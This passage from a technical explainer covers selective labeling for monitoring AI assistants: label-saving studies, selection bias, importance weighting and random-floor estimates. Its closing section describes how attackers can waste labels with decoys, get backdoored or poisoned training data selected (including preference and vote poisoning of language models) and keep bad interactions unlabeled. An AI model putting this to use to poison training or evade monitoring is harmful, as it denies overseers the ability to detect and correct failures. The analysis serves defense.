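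### Google's 10,000-fold reduction

The largest published claim comes from advertising. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google trains language models to detect ads that break its policies, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of the ads in live traffic are clickbait. Their procedure works on stored ads:

1. Give a language model a written definition of clickbait and have it mark each ad as clickbait or benign.
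2. Group similar ads into clusters, separately for each of the two verdicts.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, find pairs of ads that are close together but have different verdicts.
4. Send these pairs to experts. If there are too many, prefer pairs that cover a larger area.
5. Use some of the expert labels to test the model and the rest to train it, then repeat the procedure with the new model.

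Like uncertainty sampling, this method looks for ads near the boundary between the two verdicts. But it finds them by comparing ads, so it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Two nearly identical ads with opposite verdicts suggest a mistake even if the model's confidence in both is high.

Experts often disagree about such ads, so Krause and Chang measure agreement using *Cohen's kappa*. If two judges agree on a share p_o of ads and would agree on a share p_e by chance, it is

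$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two judges who each call 95% of ads benign would agree on 90.5% of them by chance. If they agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.47.

The table shows how well two models agreed with the experts on two tasks. The models learned either from about 100,000 crowd-worker labels or from 250 to 450 ads that the procedure selected and experts labeled.

| Model | Task | Crowd labels | Selected expert labels | Experts with each other |
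|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | simpler | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | simpler | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

In these experiments, the number of training examples fell by a factor of 220 to 400. Krause and Chang attribute the 10,000-fold reduction to larger models in production, but give no data for them.

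The experts made more judgments than there were training examples, because pairs of experts rated the ads and testing took another 150 to 250 ads. They made about 800 judgments for the harder task and up to 1,400 for the simpler one, or 70 to 125 times fewer than the crowd workers made. If an expert judgment cost ten times as much as a crowd worker's, the total cost would fall by a factor of 7 to 12.

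Part of the reduction seen in production may come from switching to large language models, which can start from a written definition. Google has said its older ad classifiers often needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of examples of violations.

### Better selection or better labelers?

Krause and Chang changed the selection and the labelers at the same time. They didn't train a model on expert labels for randomly chosen ads, or on crowd labels for the selected ones, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

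Expert labels alone probably wouldn't have been enough. About 40% of the 400 selected ads, or roughly 160, were violations. At a rate below 1%, 400 randomly chosen ads would contain at most about four violations, and the model would learn little about the variety of violations from so few, even if they were labeled perfectly.

But the number of violations alone can't explain the larger model's results. About 5% of the crowd-labeled ads, or some 5,000, carried a violation label, yet the larger model learned more from about 160. Many of the 5,000 labels were probably wrong. On the selected ads, agreement between crowd and expert labels, measured by kappa, was only 0.59 for the simpler task and 0.41 for the harder one. Krause and Chang report that a label quality above 0.8 is necessary to reliably beat crowdsourced data, so their selection procedure is unlikely to work well with careless labelers.

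A third difference was the balance of the training data. A model trained on 95% benign ads tends to classify ads as benign, which would have lowered its score on a test set that was about 40% violations. Training on fewer of the benign ads might have closed part of the gap without new labels.

The smaller model's result is the closest to a pure saving in labels, because it reached the same agreement with far fewer of them. But its agreement with experts was so low that it may have been unable to learn the tasks any better. A few hundred crowd labels might also have been enough, as about half the labels were in Ji and colleagues' preference experiment.

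Some of Google's other methods reduce the amount of reviewing without choosing better training examples. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that groups similar ads, has a language model review one from each group, and applies its verdict to the rest. This would also help with the imaginary service's thousand tax-form requests, though one wrong verdict would then apply to the whole group.

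### Failures that nobody has labeled yet

OpenAI's classifier scores text only on its eight categories. If an assistant politely recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, the answer might score close to zero in all of them. Its scores would then be neither above a threshold nor near 0.5, so only random sampling could select it for labeling.

With the imaginary service's random floor of 0.1%, a new kind of failure that occurs ten times a day gets its first label after 100 days on average, compared with 20 days if all labels were random. Using a selector to find known failures faster can therefore delay the discovery of new ones.

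Even then, the label may not reveal the problem. If the form lists eight categories and none covers a dangerous dose, the labeler has to leave them all blank, and the example enters the training data as safe. The form needs an option for other problems, and someone needs to read what labelers write there.

A familiar kind of failure can also be hard to find if it takes an unfamiliar form. Only about 5% of OpenAI's training examples were in languages other than English, and Markov and colleagues hadn't rigorously tested the classifier on such text. A threat in one of these languages might score as low as a new kind of failure.

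Novelty scores can pick out some of these interactions, but only if they look unusual to the network. *Red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, doesn't have this limitation. OpenAI's red team found that a "#" symbol raised the classifier's score for hateful content, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The above-threshold route could have found this too, because false alarms have high scores, but missed cases have low scores, so finding them depends more on people's imagination. OpenAI's developers repeated the red-teaming for each new version but noted that their approach didn't scale.

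User reports don't depend on a classifier's score either. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, the company's teams acted on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in the year before, because its Gemini models helped process them. Reports work best for problems users can see, since someone who believes a false answer has no reason to report it.

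Another option is to check the traffic with a different model. *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов* (Antipov, 2026) describes an outside check in which specialists ran 188,000 ads through Gemma, Google's openly available language model, and found thousands of problem ads that had already passed moderation. A second model helps only where its mistakes differ from the first one's, and two models trained on similar data may miss the same things.

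Once someone has noticed a new kind of failure, developers can respond quickly. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that retrieves relevant examples and adds them to a language model's prompt, so the model can apply them without retraining. The paper reports that this method can enforce a rule against a new kind of violation within days. At the imaginary service, most of the delay would therefore be the 100 days before anyone labels the first case.

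## How does selective labeling distort the sample, and can weighting repair it?

The better a selector is at finding unusual interactions, the less its labeled sample resembles the traffic. This selection bias can harm training, because a model may learn an error that no later label corrects. It also means that the share of bad interactions in the sample no longer reflects their share of the traffic. Developers who recorded the selection probabilities can correct for the bias by weighting the labels, but this makes the estimates noisier.

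### How training settles on the wrong model

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example in which a learner stays wrong no matter how many labels it gets. If we apply the example to the purchasing agent from the theory section, the purchases fall into four groups, ordered from smallest to largest amount. The learner must again find one cutoff, where purchases above it are labeled 1 (the agent should have asked the user) and those below it are labeled 0.

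| Amounts | Share of purchases | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 45% | 0 |
| Lower middle | 5% | 1 |
| Upper middle | 5% | 0 in the lower half, 1 in the upper half |
| Large | 45% | 1 |

No cutoff classifies every case correctly. The best one lies just above the small amounts and mislabels only the lower half of the upper-middle group, giving an error rate of 2.5%.

If a learner starts with ten random labels, there is a 35% chance that they cover only small and large amounts. The learner then puts its cutoff between the two, which in this example means inside the upper-middle group, and queries the amounts closest to the cutoff. These and all later queries fall in the upper-middle group. The cutoff converges to the middle of that group, where it mislabels all the lower-middle purchases, for an error of 5%. The learner never queries those purchases because it assigns them a 0 with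 high confidence. Cohn and colleagues' network missed a whole patch of inputs for the same reason.

Dasgupta and Hsu propose sorting the unlabeled examples into clusters and querying random members of each. Their algorithm splits clusters with mixed labels and sends fewer queries to clusters whose labels nearly all agree. If the data fall into m almost pure clusters, the number of labels it needs is roughly proportional to m. The algorithm can still do worse than random labeling. Suppose half the examples have random labels that further splitting can't separate, while in the other half 5% of the labels differ from the rest and splitting would separate them. The algorithm sends ten times as many queries to the half with random labels, where they don't help.

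### Why the raw failure rate is wrong

Suppose the imaginary service's selector flags 1,000 interactions a day, including 150 of the 200 bad ones. The service labels each flagged interaction with probability 0.4, which uses about 400 labels. The remaining 100 labels go to the other 99,000 interactions, so each has a 1/990 probability of being selected.

Selective labeling finds about 60 bad interactions a day, compared with one under random labeling. But 60 out of 500 labeled interactions is a failure rate of 12%, while the true rate is 0.2%. Multiplying the raw rate by the day's traffic would give 12,000 bad interactions instead of 200.

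The raw rate can't show trends either. If retraining improved the selector so that it flagged 180 bad interactions, the rate would rise to 14.4% even though the assistant hadn't changed. A developer watching that number might roll back a good release.

### Weighting by the selection probability

The standard correction gives each labeled interaction an importance weight of 1/π, where π is its selection probability. If yᵢ is 1 for a bad interaction and 0 for an acceptable one, the estimated number of bad interactions is

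$$\hat B = \sum_{i\ \text{labeled}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

A bad interaction adds 1/π to this total with probability π and nothing otherwise, so it adds exactly 1 on average. In the example, each flagged bad interaction counts as 2.5 and each unflagged one as 990. The average estimate is therefore

$$150 \times 0.4 \times 2.5 + 50 \times \tfrac{1}{990} \times 990 = 200$$

The weights remove the bias, but a small selection probability makes the estimate erratic. If the service decides on each interaction independently, a bad interaction contributes a variance of

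$$\pi \left(\frac{1}{\pi}\right)^2 - 1 = \frac{1}{\pi} - 1$$

This is 1.5 for a flagged interaction and 989 for an unflagged one. The total is 150 × 1.5 + 50 × 989 = 49,675, so the standard deviation is about 223. With 500 random labels, every bad interaction has a 1/200 chance of selection and contributes 199, so the total is 39,800 and the standard deviation is about 200. The selector finds 60 times as many bad interactions as random labeling does, but gives a slightly worse estimate of how many there are.

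Nearly all the variance comes from the 50 bad interactions the selector missed. On 95% of days, none of them gets a label and the estimate is close to 150. On most of the remaining days, exactly one does, and the estimate jumps to about 1,140. Averaging over 30 days reduces the standard deviation to 41, assuming the failure rate stays the same for the month.

Capping the weights at 100 would reduce the estimate's typical error from 223 to about 52, with the estimate averaging 155. However, the cap works well here only because the selector missed few bad interactions. If it had missed 500 instead of 50, the capped estimate would average about 200 when the true number was 650, and developers could not tell from the estimate that it was too low.

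Weighting cannot correct for interactions that have no chance of being selected. If the service labeled only flagged interactions, its estimate would stay near 150, and the missing 50 would never appear in the data.

### Training with importance weights

Beygelzimer and colleagues apply the same weights to training. Their method, importance weighted active learning, handles each interaction as it arrives:

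1. Compute a selection probability p from the interaction and the labels collected so far.
2. Query the label with probability p.
3. If the label arrives, store the example with a weight of 1/p.
4. Pick the model with the smallest total weighted loss on the stored examples.

The purchasing example shows why the weights matter. Suppose the selector receives 10,000 purchases, queries every one in the upper-middle group and applies a random floor of 10% to the rest. It then gets labels for about 50 of the 500 lower-middle purchases it previously missed. The bad cutoff gets those 50 wrong, while the best cutoff gets 250 upper-middle purchases wrong, so training without weights still picks the bad cutoff. With weights, each of the 50 errors counts as ten, so the bad cutoff has a weighted total of 500 errors against 250 for the best cutoff, and training picks the best one.

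Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the method eventually finds the best available model for any distribution of inputs and labels, as long as every selection probability stays above some fixed minimum. But it may need up to 2/p² times as many labels as ordinary training, where p is now that minimum. That is 200 times as many for a minimum of 10%, and two million times as many for the 0.1% minimum in the imaginary service's selector.

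A more careful choice of p avoids this. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate models that have done nearly as well as the best one so far. It scales losses to lie between 0 and 1 and sets p to the largest possible difference in loss between any two candidates on the new input. When it compares two candidates, it divides their difference in loss by p, and the result can't exceed 1 because p is at least as large as that difference. Weights are therefore large only on examples where all the candidates would have about the same loss, whatever the label. The algorithm never needs many more labels than ordinary training to reach the same accuracy, even without a floor on p.

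Nobody can track every candidate for a large neural network, so practical versions use a small ensemble. Beygelzimer and colleagues trained ten decision trees on an initial tenth of the data and used a floor of 10%. On five standard datasets, the method queried between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error was at most 0.8 percentage points higher than with all the labels, and on two of the datasets it was lower. They didn't compare it with a random sample of the same size, so random sampling may have achieved some of the same saving.

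Weighting can also make a classifier less accurate. In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog (2022) built a dataset with two dense clusters inside a sparse ring of outliers, where each outlier had the opposite label to the nearest cluster. With 10,000 examples to choose from, a classifier trained on the weighted selection had an error of 2.1%, compared with 1.6% for one trained on a random selection. In many runs, a single heavily weighted outlier had skewed the classifier. They had to tune the ring carefully to produce the effect, so an effect this strong may be uncommon.

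The imaginary service would have a different problem. Its 100 unflagged labels have a total weight of 99,000 and its 400 flagged labels have a total weight of 1,000, so weighted training would give 99% of the influence to a fifth of the labels and almost none to the 60 bad interactions. A common rule of thumb estimates how many equally weighted labels would be as informative by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. For these 500 labels, the result is about 102.

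### Why neural networks may not need the weights

A selector that uses only the input changes which inputs get labeled, but not how likely each label is for a given input. A model that can learn the right answer for each kind of input separately therefore doesn't need weights to correct for how often each kind appears. A simpler model, such as a single cutoff or a straight line, has to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others, and without weights it will base that trade on the wrong frequencies.

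Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, tested the difference. They worked with pools, where the probabilities change after every pick because the learner never picks the same example twice. For a pool of N examples and a budget of M labels, their preferred correction gives the m-th label the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

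Here q_m is the probability that the learner would pick that example from those still unlabeled. If every remaining example was equally likely to be picked, the weight is exactly 1. For the first of 500 labels from a pool of 100,000, the weight is about 0.1 if the example was ten times as likely as average to be picked, and about 10 if it was a tenth as likely. A simpler version of the correction is also unbiased, but it needlessly gives more weight to early labels and is usually noisier.

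The weights helped linear regression a lot. Even with few labels, the fitted line was nearly as good as one fitted to the whole pool. The weights didn't help a neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained on images of handwritten digits from a dataset with classes of unequal size and some wrong labels. They removed the bias from the estimated loss without making the estimate noisier, but the trained network was slightly worse on new images. In three variations of the experiment, weighting either made little difference or did slight harm.

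Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low an estimate of its loss on new data. Active learning picks difficult examples, which pushes the estimate up. On the digits, the two biases were about the same size and partly canceled out, so removing one exposed the other. In effect, training on difficult examples stopped the network from becoming overconfident.

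They recommend correcting the bias when the model is unlikely to overfit, or when the aim is to measure a finished model. Nobody in these studies trained a language model, so applying this advice to assistants is a guess. For the imaginary service, the advice would mean training on the 500 labels without weights (or with mild ones) and using the full weights only to estimate the failure rate. The explanation also holds only if every kind of input gets some labels. A flexible network can't learn the right answer for a kind of interaction that the selector always skips.

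### Reusing labels for another model

Developers often keep labels longer than the model that helped choose them. They may replace the assistant's underlying model, or select interactions with a small model because scoring all the traffic with the large one would take too much computing. Van Tulder and Loog call labels reusable if another model learns at least as much from them as it would from the same number of labels on randomly chosen examples.

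Selected labels can fail this test even with perfect weights. In one of their examples, the inputs form four clusters on a line, with labels that alternate between + and −. The two middle clusters contain 98% of the data and the outer ones 1% each. A linear model can separate the middle clusters but can't also classify the outer ones correctly, so outer labels don't help it and it mostly queries the middle. A more flexible model could classify all four clusters correctly, but the selection includes few outer labels. With small samples, the flexible model learned more from random labels than from the selected ones. Weighting gives the outer clusters the right influence on average but doesn't add the missing examples.

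Results on four public datasets were mixed. A linear model always chose which examples to label, and six other classifiers trained on those labels. On Arabic handwriting data, one of the six did better with the weighted selection than with random labels, and much worse with plain uncertainty sampling. Elsewhere, the weighted selection did worse than random labels, and in quite a few cases, dropping the weights improved the result. Van Tulder and Loog found no way to predict the outcome in advance.

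They also asked what would guarantee reusability on every problem. The old model would have to be able to represent everything the new one can, and its best solution would have to be available to the new model too. In practice, the two would have to be almost identical. Reuse will still work most of the time for many pairs of models that don't meet this strict standard. But a new assistant is usually more capable than the old one, which is the case their four-cluster example covers.

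Two models in the same system may need different labels, as the reward model and the language model did in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment. A random sample has the advantage of not being chosen to suit a particular model. If the imaginary service changed its underlying model, the labels from its unflagged traffic, which include hardly any failures, would probably still lose less of their usefulness than the other 400.

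### The price of a random sample

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to label a separate random sample, chosen without the selector. The number of labels needed depends mainly on how rare the failure is. Suppose the service uses 100 of its 500 daily labels this way. If 20% of answers are unhelpful, a week of random labels estimates that rate with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Estimating a failure rate of 0.2% with a standard deviation of a quarter of its value takes about 8,000 random labels, or 80 days. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the rate takes about 50,000 labels, or more than 16 months.

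Once developers have used those labels to measure the current version, they can train the next one on them. They then need a fresh sample to measure the new version, because a model does better on examples it has trained on.

A random floor needs fewer labels for this purpose than a separate sample, because it doesn't use labels on flagged interactions that the selector already covers. The table shows what happens when the service in the worked example changes the size of its floor while labeling 500 interactions a day.

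| Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Bad interactions found | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 75 | 150 | 12 |
| 400 | 100 | 60 | 200 | 223 |
| 250 | 250 | 38 | 200 | 142 |
| 75 | 425 | 11 | 200 | 116 |
| 5 | 495 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

The bottom row is ordinary random labeling. The first row has by far the smallest standard deviation but is the most misleading, because its estimate is consistently wrong. The row with 425 unflagged labels gives about the best estimate possible with 500 labels and this selector. It is as precise as about 1,500 random labels, but it finds only 11 bad interactions a day instead of 60. A service that needs both precise estimates and many bad interactions could label mostly flagged interactions in normal weeks and mostly unflagged ones in the week after a release.

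OpenAI's moderation team also labeled some texts at random. A service with a small budget can use such a sample to at least set an upper limit on the rate of bad interactions. If 1,500 randomly chosen interactions include no bad ones, the developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.2%.

### Combining labels with predictions

An estimate can also make use of the interactions that nobody labels, because the model has a prediction for each of them. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, estimate an average over n interactions by

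$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i + (y_i - f_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

Here fᵢ is the model's prediction, yᵢ is the label, and ξᵢ is 1 if the service queried the label and 0 if it didn't. The estimate starts from the average prediction and uses the weighted labels to correct the model's errors. It is unbiased however bad the model is, provided that every selection probability is positive. The variance that comes from choosing labels depends on

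$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i)^2 \left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right)$$

so only interactions with wrong predictions add noise. The best selection probability is proportional to the typical size of the error on that kind of input (more exactly, to the root of its average square), which is close to uncertainty sampling if the model knows where it is likely to be wrong.

Suppose the service wants to know what share of its 100,000 conversations answered the user's question, and the true share is 60%. A model predicts yes or no for each conversation. Its predictions have low confidence for 20,000 conversations, and half of those predictions are wrong. Its predictions for the other 80,000 have high confidence, and 1% of those are wrong. With 500 labels, the standard deviations are as follows.

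| Method | Unsure labels | Confident labels | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels alone | 100 | 400 | 2.2 points |
| Random labels and predictions | 100 | 400 | 1.5 points |
| Selected labels and predictions | 300 | 200 | 1.0 points |
| Nearly all labels on unsure conversations | 496 | 4 | 4.0 points |

The 300–200 split gives the service the precision of about 2,500 random labels. The selector itself contributes a factor of about 2.2, compared with random labels that also use the predictions. In the last row, each labeled confident error counts 20,000 times, and the result is worse than ignoring the model.

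Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing the selector's probabilities with uniform ones, which amounts to a random floor. When the model updates as labels arrive, they default to an equal mix, which produces the 300–200 split above. In tests on opinion surveys, census data and protein research, they report needing over 80% fewer labels than a random sample without predictions. Part of that reduction comes from the predictions, so the figure overstates the selector's contribution.

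The method helps little when the model misses rare failures. Suppose the imaginary service's model gives each flagged interaction a 15% chance of being bad and all the others a chance near zero. The 50 missed failures are then the largest prediction errors, so the standard deviation in the worked example stays at about 223.

Later papers have focused on poor uncertainty scores. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that active inference based on such scores can give overly noisy estimates and wide confidence intervals. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also call it brittle when the scores are poor, and fit a smooth rule that turns the scores into selection probabilities chosen to minimize variance. This matters for language models because some researchers now use a model's stated confidence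 to decide which labels to collect. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) mentions one such method, by Gligorić and colleagues.

A much simpler procedure is hard to improve on. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted responses into ten bins by the score an automatic judge gave them, labeled the same share of each bin at random, and averaged the human labels, weighting each bin by its size. They tested this on three datasets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems, labeling a quarter of the items each time. On the preference data, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher without the bins. With the bins, even the best possible linear correction based on the scores lowered the error by only 1% to 5%.

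They then gave more labels to bins where the judge seemed uncertain. For the question-answering systems, the effect on error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. The worst case involved a confident mistake of the kind interaction C might contain. In the highest-scoring bin, the judge was almost certain that the cited evidence supported every answer, but people agreed only 77% of the time. The rule cut that bin's labels from 25 to 5. A finite-pool version of the robust method beat uniform sampling within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the plain ten-bin average for only four.

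*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a newer method that updates its predictions as labels arrive. Across eight datasets, the method was more efficient than the earlier sequential version of active inference in the vast majority of settings, but comparisons with simpler baselines such as uniform sampling showed that the extra adaptation could also make results worse.

Adaptive selection can also make the margins of error too narrow. Liu and colleagues used some early labels to decide how to allocate the rest, then pooled them all. For the question-answering systems, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Developers of a live service will also check the failure rate every day and may act on the first alarming number. Even if each day's interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, the chance that at least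 one of a hundred daily intervals misses it is far higher than 5%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that earlier active methods guarantee their intervals only at a fixed time or for very large samples, and it develops intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them.

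## What happens when someone chooses inputs to mislead the selector?

The estimates so far assume that users only send requests they want help with. But anyone who can use the assistant can also send messages designed to influence which interactions get labeled. A competitor might do this to make the assistant worse, and a scammer might do it so that the assistant keeps answering requests a labeler would object to.

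### What an attacker might want

An attacker could have three aims. The first is to use up labels on *decoys*, harmless interactions that score highly, so that fewer labels are left for real failures. The second is to get harmful training data selected, so that the next version of the model learns something the attacker wants. The third is to keep the selector from querying bad interactions, so that nobody notices or corrects them.

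| Aim | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Waste labels | roughly what scores highly | enough accounts to send many interactions |
| Get harmful data selected | what scores highly, and how a label for it would change the model | the content of a few interactions, and sometimes their labels |
| Keep bad interactions unlabeled | what scores low | only the interactions they want to hide |

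Researchers call an attack *white box* if the attacker knows everything about the model and its defenses, and *black box* if the attacker can only send inputs and observe the results. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, argue that developers shouldn't count on keeping a model secret, but that an attacker is less likely to have full knowledge of a detector running alongside it. Similarly, users of the imaginary service don't see which interactions get labels (unless the selector asks them for feedback), so an attacker has trouble finding out which inputs mislead the selector. But an attacker can observe some of what a score measures, such as whether the assistant answers the same question consistently.

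### Decoys

In the worked example, the imaginary service labels 400 of its 1,000 flagged interactions each day, and 150 of the 1,000 are bad. Suppose an attacker adds 5,000 decoys that the selector also flags. The chance that a flagged interaction is labeled falls from 400/1,000 = 40% to 400/6,000 = 6.7%. About 333 of the 400 labels now go to decoys, and the service finds 10 bad interactions instead of 60.

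This is a large loss, but 10 a day is still about ten times what random labeling would find. To reduce that to one a day, the attacker would need about 59,000 decoys, which is more than half the service's normal traffic.

Decoys do much less damage to the estimated number of bad interactions. If labelers correctly mark the decoys as acceptable, the weight of a flagged interaction rises from 2.5 to 15 and the average estimate stays at 200. The standard deviation rises only from 223 to 227, because most of it still comes from the 50 missed failures.

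The service could keep finding 60 bad interactions by holding the selection probability at 40%, but it would then need 2,400 labels for flagged interactions instead of 400. At five minutes each, these would take 200 hours of work a day. Pacing the budget therefore limits what the developers spend, but the service misses more failures.

### Harmful training data

An attacker who wants to change the model needs far fewer interactions than one who wants to waste labels. If the attacker sends 50 interactions a day that the selector flags, about 19 of them get labels, which is 3.8% of the day's training data. Random labeling would select one of them every four days on average. The selector makes this attacker about 76 times as influential because it concentrates the labels on a small part of the traffic, which is also why it finds so many failures.

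In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on small image classifiers. The attacker wanted to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden pattern that makes the model assign any image containing it to a class the attacker chose. The altered images looked normal and got correct labels, so careful labelers would not have stopped the attack.

Each classifier had already been trained and was adapting to distorted images, such as blurred ones. The selector queried 10% of a stored pool over ten rounds. The attacker had altered 0.5% or 1% of the images in the pool so that they contained a particular pattern and the selector scored them highly. In the most successful case, the final model assigned 94% of test images with the pattern to the class the attacker had chosen.

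Most results were lower. The table shows the averages for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, when the attacker altered 0.5% of the pool.

| Selector | Altered images that got labels | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 95.8% | 48.2% |

Under least-confidence selection, altered images made up about 4.8% of the labeled data, compared with 0.4% under random selection. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't noticeably fall, so a developer who monitored only that accuracy would have missed the attack. A different kind of hidden pattern was largely ineffective, even when every altered image was labeled.

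The attack depended on detailed knowledge of the model. The attacker had the model's current parameters and could alter images before the selector saw them. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the images using a different model, the selector picked them about as often as random selection would, and the attack was no more effective than against random selection. Two models with similar accuracy were often uncertain about different images.

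The attack in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) requires less knowledge. The target learner used a public pretrained network to turn each image or sound into a list of features, and trained only a small classifier on top. The attacker knew which network the learner used, but not the classifier or the selection rule. The attacker could still make inputs that looked or sounded normal to people but received nearly identical features from the network.

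These inputs had different correct labels but were indistinguishable to the classifier, so it received contradictory labels and its predictions stayed uncertain. Because the selector used entropy, it kept selecting them for labeling. In effect, the attacker had created aleatoric uncertainty even though the labels were accurate.

The learner started with 20 ordinary examples and then queried 500 more from a pool that included 500 altered ones. On a set of photographs, it queried only altered images, although ordinary ones outnumbered them eight to one. The attack cut accuracy from 86% to 35% with a one-layer classifier, but only from 84% to 70% with a two-layer one. On short spoken commands, accuracy fell from about 25% to 14% with either classifier, though 25% is already poor for choosing among ten commands.

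Some of the damage may simply have come from wasted labels, because the one-layer classifier learned only from its first 20 examples and the altered ones. Müller and Böttinger don't report how accurate it would have been with only those 20.

A selector that used mutual information might resist this attack better than one that used entropy. After enough contradictory labels, all the members of an ensemble should predict an even split for these inputs, and its score for them would fall toward zero. Müller and Böttinger didn't test this. They did find that training the pretrained network along with the classifier canceled the attack completely. But training both takes many more labels and much more computing, so it isn't possible at the start, when the learner has few labels.

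### From images to language models

These attacks should be harder to carry out on a chat service. Small changes to thousands of pixels can be invisible, but a labeler who reads a conversation may notice odd text. Companies also usually keep the parameters of their best models private, and the attack by Zhi and colleagues didn't work without access to them.

Other differences favor the attacker. Melikidze and colleagues built their ensemble on a publicly available reward model. If a service did the same, attackers could compute much of the score themselves. An ensemble whose heads all use the features of one fixed public network would resemble the system that Müller and Böttinger attacked. Labeling budgets are also smaller relative to traffic. An attacker can have at most ten times the influence they would have under random selection if the selector picks 10% of inputs for labeling, but up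 to 200 times if it picks 0.5%, as the imaginary service's selector does.

No published study appears to have tested an attack on a selector that chooses preference comparisons. Existing studies of preference data put the harmful comparisons straight into the training set. *SAFER* (2025) cites two such results. In one, from *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), replacing as little as 0.5% of the data planted a backdoor in a language model. In the other, reversing 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model.

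For the imaginary service, 0.5% of the training data is 2.5 labels a day. Under random labeling, an attacker would need to send 500 interactions a day to get that many labeled. If the selector flagged every interaction the attacker sent, about six a day would be enough.

This comparison probably makes the attack look too easy, because the attackers in these studies also controlled the content of the training data. Someone who only sends interactions to the imaginary service would have to get a trusted labeler to prefer the harmful response. Findings also differ on how much harmful data an attack needs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis that found an attacker may have to add a large number of comparisons to mislead a model. Using a larger model is unlikely to solve the problem. According to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025),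 one study of backdoors in preference data found that larger models weren't inherently more resistant and often generalized the harmful behavior more strongly.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Hypnosis* that an attacker's task is easier if developers train on users' votes. They first put false statements directly into the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, as 10% of 2,000 examples. The model then picked the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of its answers to open questions. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. They report that a user who could only write prompts and vote on the responses also taught the model false facts, fake financial news and insecure programming habits.

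Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data, and a few hundred were enough in their experiments. This matters for large services, where a single user would rarely supply a tenth of the feedback. They didn't test a selector, but one could make the problem worse, because malicious votes have the most effect where the model is undecided between two responses, and an uncertainty score favors those same interactions. Developers can avoid this by using votes only to help decide what a trusted labeler reads.

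### Hiding failures

If someone disguises failures well enough to go unflagged, only the random floor can catch them. If 50 bad interactions a day go unflagged and each has a 1/990 chance, the chance that at least one gets a label is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{990}\right)^{50} \approx 5\%$$

The first label arrives after about 20 days on average. If all 200 bad interactions went unflagged, the chance of labeling at least one would be about 18% a day, and the average wait would be between five and six days. A floor can therefore reveal a failure that keeps happening, but it offers almost no protection against someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

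An attacker who controls some of the labels can create a blind spot in the selector. Suppose the purchasing agent should ask the user about every amount above 0.5, but the attacker labels an early purchase of 0.8 as one that didn't require asking. A learner that treats every label as correct will place the cutoff above 0.8. It will never again query anything between 0.5 and 0.8, so it will make the wrong decision on 30% of purchases, however many correct labels it receives later.

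Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, contrast this with ordinary training on every label, which recovers as long as false labels become a shrinking share of the data. Their algorithm avoids permanent blind spots by never fully ruling out a classifier. It chooses which labels to request based on how much worse each classifier seems than the best one. If the attacker corrupts the labels of C out of n interactions, the algorithm needs up to about C extra labels and its error rises by up to about C/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 100 corrupted labels among the imaginary service's 100,000 interactions, that is up to about 100 extra labels and 0.1 percentage points of added error. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, so a service with a large neural network would need an approximation.

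### Querying wherever an attack could matter

The method in Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, also protects against altered inputs. It assumes that the attacker has corrupted at most a share η of m examples, and goes through them in order:

1. Keep every classifier that contradicts at most ηm of the labels so far.
2. Query the next example if any two of the remaining classifiers disagree about it.
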